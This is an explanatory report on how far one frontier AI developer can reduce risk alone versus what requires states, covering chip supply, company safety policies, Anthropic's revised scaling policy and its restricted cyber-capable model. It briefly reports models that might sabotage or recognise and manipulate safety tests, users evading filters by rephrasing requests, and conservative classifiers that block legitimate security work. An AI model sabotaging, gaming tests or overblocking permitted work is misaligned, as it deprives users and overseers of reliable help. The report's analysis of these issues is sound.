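# What One AI Developer Can Do About Risk Alone, and What Requires Governments

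## What a developer controls and what only a state can do

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the most capable level. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known, and Meta and SpaceXAI also run large programmes. Their models write software, work on research problems and, as agents, carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment with an advisory panel from over 30 countries and international bodies, sorts the dangers of these models into malicious use (such as help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack), malfunctions (including loss of human control over a system) and wider disruption of society.

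A developer can reduce some of these dangers on its own. It can refuse a customer, improve its computer security or decide not to release a model. But no company can ban chip sales, order a competitor to stop training or commit a foreign government to anything. What a developer can do alone depends on who controls each stage between making the chips and using the model.

### From the chip to the user

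Modern AI runs on specialised chips whose supply depends on very few firms. Atradius, a trade credit insurer, singles out Nvidia in the United States, which leads in design; TSMC in Taiwan, which manufactures the most advanced chips; and ASML in the Netherlands, which builds the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the circuits. TSMC also controls roughly 90% of the capacity for advanced packaging, the step that joins the parts into a working chip, according to Global Trade Review's *Highly concentrated trade flows pose growing risks to AI supply chain*. A government with jurisdiction over one of these firms has much more influence over it than an AI developer, which is a customer. In *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett (2026) argues that states could feasibly monitor the production of new AI chips because so few factories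 make them.

Developers also often rent the data-centre capacity they use. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of what they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that, at that date, OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, and Anthropic about 1.2 million. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Some of these suppliers are also competitors. Google trains its own frontier models, and so does SpaceX, which now rents capacity to both Anthropic and Google.

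Developers' ties to cloud companies last for years. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic has committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services over a decade. A developer decides what to run on the machines it rents, but it has no say over who rents the others. If it gives up its capacity, the cloud company can rent it to another developer.

A developer has the most authority over training. Its staff first collect and filter data. They then pre-train the model on billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. In post-training they refine the model, partly by rewarding wanted answers and penalising unwanted ones. The developer chooses the data, sets the rules for what the model should refuse, and can stop the run at any point. But its knowledge of the model is incomplete. Bengio and colleagues report that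 researchers often cannot trace how an input leads to an output, and that pre-release tests do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use.

Training produces a model's weights, a very long list of numbers that determines how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's consent. Barnett puts the weights of the leading downloadable models at around one terabyte, which would fit on a portable drive. He notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a single cluster of a few chips can run it, so a thief wouldn't need data centres like the developer's. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, public case of stolen weights, though they thought current security might not hold against sophisticated attackers.

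Most customers never have access to the model's weights. They use an app or an application programming interface (API), through which their software sends requests to a model running on the developer's or a cloud provider's computers and receives only the answers. The big cloud companies also host APIs for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, so a developer may depend on a partner to apply the limits it places on customers.

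A developer has several options between secrecy and full publication. It can keep the model for internal use, offer it through an app or an API, or let API customers fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own data. It can also release an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, with or without the training data and code. A developer can close an API account or replace a hosted model overnight, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. Users of an open-weight model can remove its refusals, and a later fix reaches only those who choose to install it.

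The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes the controls that its members use or study at the last stage of the chain, where the user reaches the model: checking who a user is, giving different users different levels of access, releasing a model in stages, and running automated filters over requests and answers. Users can get around these controls by rephrasing a forbidden request or breaking it into harmless-looking pieces. The developer also has little control over an answer once it has left the API. A user can, for example, train another model on a large collection of answers. This technique, called distillation, can pass on some of the original model's abilities without theft of its weights.

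### The measures that companies already list

Companies have written down many of the steps open to them. In October 2023 the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) set out nine kinds of practice for developers to consider, and stated that it mandated no particular combination. Twelve companies had published safety policies by December 2025, when METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared them. METR, which introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, counted how many contained each element:

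| Element of the policy | Companies, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on models in use | 12 |
| Internal or external accountability | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Thresholds of dangerous capability | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests that draw out a model's full ability | 7 |

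Every element concerns the company's own models, computers or procedures, and none governs the chip supply or what a competitor does. Fewer companies promise to halt development than promise safeguards, as one might expect, since a halt is a much greater sacrifice. Companies can also change their promises. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, citing collective action problems, according to an updated version of *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). In a collective action problem, everyone would gain if all made a sacrifice, but anyone who makes it alone loses.

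### Where the authority comes from

A company's power over its models comes from ordinary law. It owns its code and holds the weights, so it may withhold or delete them. Its contracts bind customers to terms of use and require cloud providers to keep its data secure. As an employer, it can tell an engineer to stop a training run and dismiss one who refuses.

A developer's control weakens quickly outside the company. Owning a model is little help when a copy is on a server in a country whose courts will not act. A contract binds only those who signed it. An employee who resigns takes years of know-how to the next employer, despite any confidentiality clause.

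Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, arrange safety steps by the authority they require. A laboratory needs no one else's agreement to publish who inside it can stop a release, and could do so next week. It needs a contract to give an outsider that power, and they argue that a law is needed to make the arrangement last.

A state can legally compel developers to keep safety promises they could otherwise quietly drop. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. But each company still writes its own framework, so the law does more to ensure that companies follow their frameworks than to ensure any particular level of safety.

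A state can also prohibit activities. Export controls, for example, are laws that require government permission to send listed goods, software or technology abroad or to foreign persons. They cover advanced chips and, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes, equipment for making them, such as ASML's lithography machines. Governments can also restrict finished models. In *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*, Roytburg (2026) identified the government's power to shut down Anthropic's models as a difficulty for the company's planned share sale.

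A state can also grant exemptions from its own laws. Antitrust law, called competition law in Europe, forbids certain agreements between competitors, such as agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit production. It exists to protect buyers, and good intentions are generally not a defence. A company may decide on its own to sell less, but agreeing with a rival to do so can be illegal unless the law exempts it. One such exemption is a 1922 American statute that lets farmers market their produce together through cooperatives.

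Governments also have access to classified threat information that developers lack, as Bengio and colleagues point out. For example, a government may know who is preparing the next attack on a company's network, when the company itself sees only the attacks that reach it. Finally, only states can make treaties. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an international AI agency and an agreement on secure chips, alongside national regulation and a US-led partnership between allied governments and companies. No developer could create the agency or the agreement, however much it spent.

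States face limits too. Major legislation typically takes years, while the best models improve from month to month. Officials depend on developers for much of what they know about training data, internal tests and safety problems. And a country's laws apply only within its borders, but a model trained elsewhere can still do harm there.

### Four questions to ask of any measure

Whether a developer can carry a measure through, or can only ask for it, comes down to four questions.

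1. *Does the measure act only on the developer's own systems?* A café owner can clear the nuts out of her own kitchen, but not out of the bakery that delivers her bread. A filter on a developer's API is a matter for its own kitchen. A competitor's supply of chips is not.

2. *Does it still reduce risk if rivals do not copy it?* A driver who repairs his brakes makes the road safer whatever other drivers do. A shopkeeper who refuses to sell fireworks to teenagers achieves much less if the shop across the street sells them. In the same way, a developer that keeps its own agents from breaking into other people's computers removes a danger outright, but its refusal to help with a weapon counts for less when an equally capable model will help. The usual term here is marginal risk, the risk that one developer's models add to the risk already posed by everyone else's. It needs careful handling. If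 every company reasons that its own release adds little to what is already out there, the total can still climb a long way, and Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases can add up.

3. *Does it need legal permission or compulsion?* A publican may close at nine any evening she likes. If all the pubs in town agree to close at nine, the competition authority may object, and they need its permission or an exemption. If one pub refuses to join in, only a licensing law can shut its doors.

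4. *Does it need another state?* A town can stop putting its own sewage into the river. If factories across the border upstream go on discharging theirs, the water stays dirty until the two governments come to terms. A limit on the most powerful training runs has this shape, because the runs could move to, or simply continue in, a country that has not accepted the limit.

Some measures that a developer can take alone may not work unless other developers take them too. Any developer can pause training tomorrow by telling its staff to stop, but Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that a company that pauses while the rest continue could lose its place at the frontier and leave the world no safer. Other measures require a state but do not depend on what rivals do. For example, a company cannot produce an intelligence service's warning of an attack on its network, but the warning helps protect the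 company's model weights whether or not any rival acts.

Governments, too, can do some things alone but need other governments for the rest. One government could ban large training runs on its own territory, but Barnett thinks it would then risk falling behind its rivals, so that almost any lasting restraint would require international verification. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a precedent for such verification between adversaries, the 1987 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union let each other inspect their missile sites.

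A measure that one developer adopts alone can be partly effective. Even if rivals ignore it, it may delay a harm by some months, which helps if defenders use the time. Other developers may also copy it later. Rosenbacke and colleagues base much of their case on this possibility, because the first laboratory to publish who can stop a release gives outsiders a standard for judging the others.

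## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: a company separates its own plans from its recommendations

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023, setting out which dangerous abilities it would look for in its models and what it would do if it found them. It was the first company to publish such a framework, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a 2026 assessment by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI. Until February 2026, Anthropic wrote the policy as a set of promises about its own conduct. Since then it has kept two lists, one of steps it plans to take whatever its rivals do, and another of steps it thinks the whole industry would have to take to keep catastrophic risk low. The difference between the lists is Anthropic's own estimate of how much safety it cannot provide alone.

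### The promise before 2026

The early versions consisted of if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain level of ability, such as enough skill in biology to help someone make a weapon, Anthropic would have to adopt a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). In announcing version 3, Anthropic (2026) explained that it had defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely blank, hoping to fill them in as it learned more.

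Anthropic was supposed to stop if the safeguards were not ready in time. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that would keep the risk acceptable.

In 2023, however, Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor were scaling up so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. The second version, of October 2024, included a much broader exception. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It would then press the US government to regulate. As Williams and Freund point out, this made every commitment conditional in principle. But the exception was in a footnote, and many readers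 thought the commitment to pause was binding.

The policy changed what the company built. In May 2025 Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards, chiefly automated filters meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons, and it says the RSP made it develop them. Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's later rewrite, has said that a public, written goal gave busy people a reason to cooperate on the filters, which need work from many departments. Engineers have to build them into live products and keep their running costs low, someone has to deal with annoyed customers, and the cloud companies that host the models have to run the same filters.

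The higher levels were harder. Anthropic's models began to pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. An extensive laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that stronger models are released before they finish. Anthropic had similar trouble with a threshold for models that could do all the work of an entry-level AI researcher. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but Anthropic (2026) conceded on its page of policy updates that the judgement was becoming more difficult and more subjective than the company would like.

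A company in this position has a bad incentive to find that its model falls just short of the line, because declaring that the model has crossed it would commit the company to a very expensive safeguard or a pause. Karnofsky has written that he felt this pressure, although he does not think that Anthropic made unreasonable judgments.

### The argument for rewriting it

Anthropic released version 3.0 of the policy on 24 February 2026. It said it revised the policy because the thresholds were ambiguous, the political climate had turned towards competitiveness and away from regulation, and it doubted that any single company could build the safeguards required at the higher levels. RAND, an American research institute, had concluded that meeting its highest security standard for model weights was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic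 could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

Its main justification was a collective action problem. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argues that society should care about the total risk from all developers. It reasons that if one developer paused while the rest went on without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports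 that the head of Google DeepMind had recently voiced a similar concern.

Invented numbers help show when this reasoning holds. Suppose a careful developer has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and each of its two rivals has a 3% chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of no catastrophe that year is 0.99 × 0.97 × 0.97, or about 93.1%, so the total risk is about 6.9%.

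| What happens | Careful developer | Each rival | Total yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three continue | 1% | 3% | 6.9% |
| The careful one stops and its rivals do not change | 0% | 3% | 5.9% |
| The careful one stops and its rivals become less careful | 0% | 4% | 7.8% |
| The careful one stops and its rivals relax their pace | 0% | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| Both rivals match the careful one | 1% | 1% | 3.0% |

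Stopping lowers the risk by about one percentage point if the rivals carry on as before. The gain vanishes once each rival's risk rises above roughly 3.5%, an increase of only a sixth. Such a rise is plausible because the rivals could hire the careful developer's staff, win its customers and rent its computers, and they would no longer have to match its safeguards to impress anyone. So I would not dismiss the argument as an excuse.

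Stopping could also lead rivals to slow down. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a careful company which stays near the front spurs the others to go faster. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that being ahead accelerates the field. If this pressure is strong, removing it might slow the rivals, and stopping would do more good than the simple sum suggests. Nobody has measured either effect, and a difference of half a percentage point in either direction matters as much as the careful developer's whole contribution.

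The argument also depends on the developer being careful. If its own risk were 5%, each rival's would have to climb from 3% to about 5.5% before stopping did any harm. The case for continuing therefore weakens as a company's own models become more dangerous, and the company has an obvious incentive to underestimate that danger.

The old policy measured absolute risk, which is 1% in the example. Under the new one, Anthropic may also consider marginal risk, which is about 0.9 points if the rivals do not react and zero if each rival's risk rises to 3.5%. Both measures are legitimate, but small marginal risks add up. Ten developers at 1% each would create a combined risk of 9.6%, and each could truthfully say that leaving would lower the total by less than one point.

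By far the largest improvement in the table comes when the rivals match the careful developer, which that developer cannot bring about by itself.

### The two columns

Anthropic has revised the policy several times since February, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. The policy's central table, condensed below, lists four thresholds.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
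|---|---|---|
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon: a model significantly helps people with basic technical training | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether by using the model or by stealing it |
| New types of chemical or biological weapon: a model can replace scarce experts | Apply protections at least as strong to more kinds of use; advise policymakers on detection and response | The same argument for well-funded, well-staffed attackers |
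| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings: widely trusted models could commit sabotage | Report on the models' abilities, tendencies and monitoring, and on the level of risk | A strong argument that models will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Automated research: AI replaces or dramatically speeds up top research teams | Security research, full logging of AI development, alignment assessments, tougher internal testing, reports with outside review | A strong argument that covers state-backed attackers, malicious insiders and the models' own goals |

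In the first row of the table, Anthropic's plans nearly match its recommendation. The company expects to meet the recommendation continuously, but it gives no guarantee against attackers who keep adapting.

The plan and the recommendation differ in the second row. The threshold is reached when a team with, say, millions of dollars could use a model in place of one of the few hundred specialists able to design such a weapon. Anthropic plans to extend its existing level of protection to more subjects. It recommends stronger protection, probably including security that could keep a hostile state from stealing the weights. Unlike in the first row, the company does not say that it expects to meet the recommendation.

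The third row is weaker than it looks. Anthropic again expects to meet the industry standard, but it commits only to reporting. The recommendation includes restrictions on models' access inside the company, review of the code they write, and evidence that they have no tendency to deceive. Anthropic also warns that models may learn to recognise and manipulate the tests.

The gap is widest in the fourth row. The company counts this threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress reaches double its normal rate, plausibly in large part because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling the rate means making two years of normal progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, the combined gain is ninefold, and doubling the rate would make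 it 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Doubling the researchers' productivity would not necessarily achieve this.

At that point Anthropic recommends that a developer be able to withstand attacks by top-tier states and by its own most privileged employees, including the chief executive. Anthropic itself plans serious work on these problems and expects to lead the industry, but says it cannot guarantee the safety of AI this advanced. Under the recommendation, a developer has to defend its weights only against attackers outside a credible safety regime. Cooperation matters so much because every state or company that joins the regime makes the standard easier to meet.

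Anthropic would prefer that third parties apply the recommendations in the right-hand column, governing all the relevant developers and deciding whether each one's arguments are adequate. Until such a body exists, Anthropic judges its own arguments.

The left-hand column draws on a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of non-binding goals. Anthropic grades its own progress on them, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) report mixed results. The company met one goal almost three months early, with an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons filters that matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 comparisons. It postponed a study of extreme security from May to September so staff could work on more ordinary protections, then reported broad success but admitted that it had neglected the physical controls. In October it retired a goal on keeping its models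 in line with their published principles, having achieved much of it but tested its arguments about alignment less extensively than it intended. None of the work needed a rival's consent or a government's help, and the successes are evidence that a company can make progress alone on this part of the list.

### Clauses about rivals

An appendix to version 3.4 sets out what Anthropic will do in response to its competitors. The commitments depend on whether models are "highly capable", meaning that they cross the automated research threshold.

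- If Anthropic has such a model or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The obligation ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, it will match or exceed their safety and delay until it does.
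- If a single competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up, without necessarily delaying anything.

These conditions are hard to meet. Anthropic would need to know what its rivals have built in private, and it admits that it often will not. A single careless or secretive competitor is enough to release it from the second commitment. The first is unlikely to apply for long, since the leading American companies are, on Amodei's account, rarely more than a few months apart. Karnofsky himself thinks these clauses have little upside or downside as written. Anthropic made explicit in April that it remains free to pause in other circumstances.

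Williams and Freund say the change reverses Anthropic's starting point. Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and could weaken them if its rivals were lax. It now starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if its rivals are careful or if it has a clear lead.

Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the counterpart of the RSP, OpenAI may relax its own requirements if it can confirm that a rival has released a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change. It must also remain more protective than the rival, so the least careful competitor determines OpenAI's minimum level of protection. Google DeepMind, in the 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, set no comparable minimum. It presented certain measures as recommendations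 for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption might depend on what others did. Of the three companies' documents, only Anthropic's appendix ties a delay to having a lead.

Anthropic has also added a check on its own use of marginal risk. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report on its models, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve the report. If Anthropic finds that the industry's absolute risk is high and justifies going ahead partly on the basis of marginal risk, it must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' in the report and explain how the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects directors,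 must both approve the report.

This makes it harder for two executives to talk themselves into a release. But the additional approvers are still part of Anthropic's governance, and no outsider gains a veto. Anthropic must obtain an external review if a report on a highly capable model is so heavily redacted that readers could not properly assess its conclusions, or if the Trust asks for one. A review that the Trust requests may be private.

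### Realism or retreat

Karnofsky also argues that a company should bind itself only when it can tell in advance that the promised action will be right, and that targets work best when they are ambitious and achievable. In his view, the old policy's higher levels failed on both counts because meeting them in time would probably have required a pause of years. He expects a long period in which Anthropic can no longer show that its models are safe and cannot yet persuade others that they are dangerous. A company that stopped then might look alarmist, and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He accepts that a unilateral pause could be right one day, but he objects to promising one beforehand.

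Williams and Freund were rather negative at first but became more positive. They saw three choices for Anthropic: pause and fall behind, keep the promise and use the exit, or drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the last, and they valued the Risk Reports because these also cover models the company uses only internally. Still, they thought losing the commitment made Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. A report that admits to such risks while defending the release would not alarm people the way a pause would. They also feared that other companies would copy the weaker promises without the added openness.

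Their most useful criticism, I think, is that Anthropic could have promised more without running into the collective action problem.

Setting a minimum level of staff or money for the roadmap's goals, or requiring the board to approve the most capable models, would be a small burden compared with a long pause. Competition explains why a company might refuse to promise a long pause, but it does not explain the absence of these smaller commitments. Williams and Freund also observed that a company which believes only regulation can solve the problem should campaign for it harder than Anthropic had.

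Other critics consider the change a retreat. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI as thezvi, thanked Anthropic for admitting that it would not keep its promises, but argued that it had still broken them after people had relied on them. He argued that this makes later coordination harder, both among companies and between companies and governments. The objection is serious on Anthropic's own reasoning, because if the remedy is an agreement that everyone keeps, reaching it depends partly on the parties' reputation for keeping their word. In a second post, on the policy's text, Mowshowitz found almost no meaningful commitments left about releases, since Anthropic promises to make a good argument but also judges whether the argument is good.

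Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, listed the loss of the commitment to slow or stop among reasons to doubt the company. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* recounts that Amodei answered with a list of costly choices, including strict biological filters and the delayed release of a model called Mythos. Those choices are evidence about the company's present leaders, but a binding commitment would matter most under different leaders or greater pressure.

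### The fourth threshold in November 2026

Within nine months, it was unclear whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold in the policy's most demanding row. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold by then. Figures in the private version of the report implied that progress was running at 1.97 times the baseline, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic nevertheless leaned towards thinking that the company had not yet crossed the threshold.

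On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier it had judged that its newest released model did not meet the threshold by itself. Zinner notes that the company did not say which future models it had in mind or how much it expected them to speed up its research.

Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify. Anthropic's reason may well be sound, but it means that competition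 limits what the company will show as well as what it will promise.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. He said the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied by then, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. No rival had agreed to do the same, and none of the competitor clauses clearly required it. A developer can evidently slow down alone for a period that is short compared with its lead, and Amodei called six weeks substantial for this reason.

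It is harder to tell how much the delay achieved. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check when training begins, and that the company alone will decide when its safety work is good enough. The blog still believes that Anthropic moved something, because the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

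## Claude Mythos Preview: a company restricts who may use a model

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, almost eight months before it delayed the training of its next model. Mythos Preview was a general-purpose language model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing exploits, which are programs that use such flaws to break into systems. Anthropic did not plan to offer the finished model to the public. Through an arrangement called Project Glasswing, it gave access to a group of organisations that maintain widely used software, so that they could repair their products before attackers had anything comparable. Anthropic could restrict access in this way without its rivals' consent or a government's power.

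### Why Anthropic held the model back

A software vulnerability is a mistake in code that lets an outsider do something the author never intended, such as crash the machine or take control of it. If the developers do not yet know about the flaw, it is called a zero-day. Finding one could take a skilled researcher weeks. A user gives Mythos Preview a short instruction and access to a program. The model reads the code, guesses where it might fail, tests the guesses and returns a report with a working exploit. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) explains that Anthropic did not train the model for this. The ability came with better reasoning about code and greater autonomy.

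The announcement, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Another was in a line of video software that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw. In Linux, the model combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's account to complete control of the computer.

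Anthropic was most worried about combinations of this kind. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) lists the ability to build complete attacks as one of the main reasons for the restricted release.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found a large jump in hacking ability. Mosk reports that Mythos Preview solved 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking exercises, none of which any model could solve a year earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, it completed every step in 3 of 10 attempts. But nobody was defending that network, and AISI concluded that the model could not reliably attack hardened networks on its own, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits*.

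The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the project a fantastic public-relations move and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. He has a point about finding them, since Anthropic itself says that many public models can find flaws in large numbers. Mythos Preview has a clearer lead in writing exploits. On ExploitBench, which tests this skill, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation scored it at 57.2, against 40.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 38.1 for Anthropic's best public model.

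Anthropic withheld the model partly because, it said, no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. It also expected other developers to build similarly capable models soon, so it wanted defenders to use the time before then.

### Who got in

Eleven outside organisations, all based in the United States, joined at the launch: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 unnamed organisations that build or maintain critical software. It chose organisations whose code many others depend on, because one fix to such code protects everyone who installs the update. Anthropic committed $4 million in donations to open-source security groups and up to $100 million in free usage.

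On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including operators of power, water and healthcare systems. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency reportedly got access too (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations*, 2026). To join, organisations had to meet Anthropic's security criteria (Tolomia, *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*, 2026).

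### What they found and what they fixed

Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May, according to an update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the web's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model.

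Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. A backlog formed at the steps done by people.

| Serious flaws in open-source projects, 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Of those, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Of those checked, real | 1,587 |
| Of those checked, real and confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
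| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Of those reported, patched | 75 |

Some of the 530 reports went out unchecked because maintainers preferred to get them directly. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Most of the reports were recent, so the low number of patches in May was not very surprising.

The number of fixed flaws was still low at the end of the summer. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, written for the security vendor VulnCheck, Garrity (2026) reviewed Anthropic's public ledger when the project was almost five months old. Anthropic had 26,153 findings of all severities, but only 2,736 were in the ledger. The ledger marked 202 as fixed, while Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 as patched. At that pace, about 550 entries a month, adding all the findings to the ledger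 would take about four years. Among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3%, so the headline totals probably overstate the danger removed.

Large companies repairing their own code did much better. Mosk compared 13 firms with access (the launch partners, including Anthropic, plus IBM, which joined in May) to Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude. The firms with access more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed, an increase of about 36 per firm per month, and they took no longer than before to fix reported flaws. The gain was only about 40% when measured against 26 large non-Chinese firms, according to a summary of the study reproduced in Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*. Some of those 26 firms may also have had access as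 unnamed members, which would shrink the difference.

Publishing more flaws could help attackers, who read the same notices, but Mosk found no sign of this. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of these firms' disclosed flaws within a month. That share then fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms, but the number of exploited flaws did not change. If a firm discloses twice as many flaws and attackers exploit the same number, the share halves. The result is therefore good evidence that the extra disclosures did no harm, but weaker evidence that they prevented attacks.

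### How a company controls access

Anthropic's controls grew more elaborate as it gave more people access. Its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the system that absorbed Glasswing in October.

The first step is an identity check. An individual needs a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number, and describes its security work. It must also attest that it protects its accounts, for example by replacing access keys at least every seven days, because anyone who stole a trusted account would have its privileges.

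Anthropic then assigns a tier.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who may apply | Limit on users | Target time for review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids or interbank transfers | Organisations | 25 | None; the US government takes part |

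Once a user has access, automated filters called classifiers check requests and answers for forbidden categories of work. Cycode, a security company in the programme, describes two categories. Anthropic blocks work with almost no defensive use, such as writing ransomware, for everyone. It also blocks dual-use work, such as exploiting a vulnerability, by default, but allows it for verified users. The identity check matters because an attacker and a defender may type the same question, and no filter can tell them apart from the words alone.

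Classifiers also make mistakes. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public model of the Mythos class, on 9 June and routed risky cybersecurity and biology questions to an older, weaker model. A company manager told Axios that the settings were deliberately conservative and would also divert some legitimate security work.

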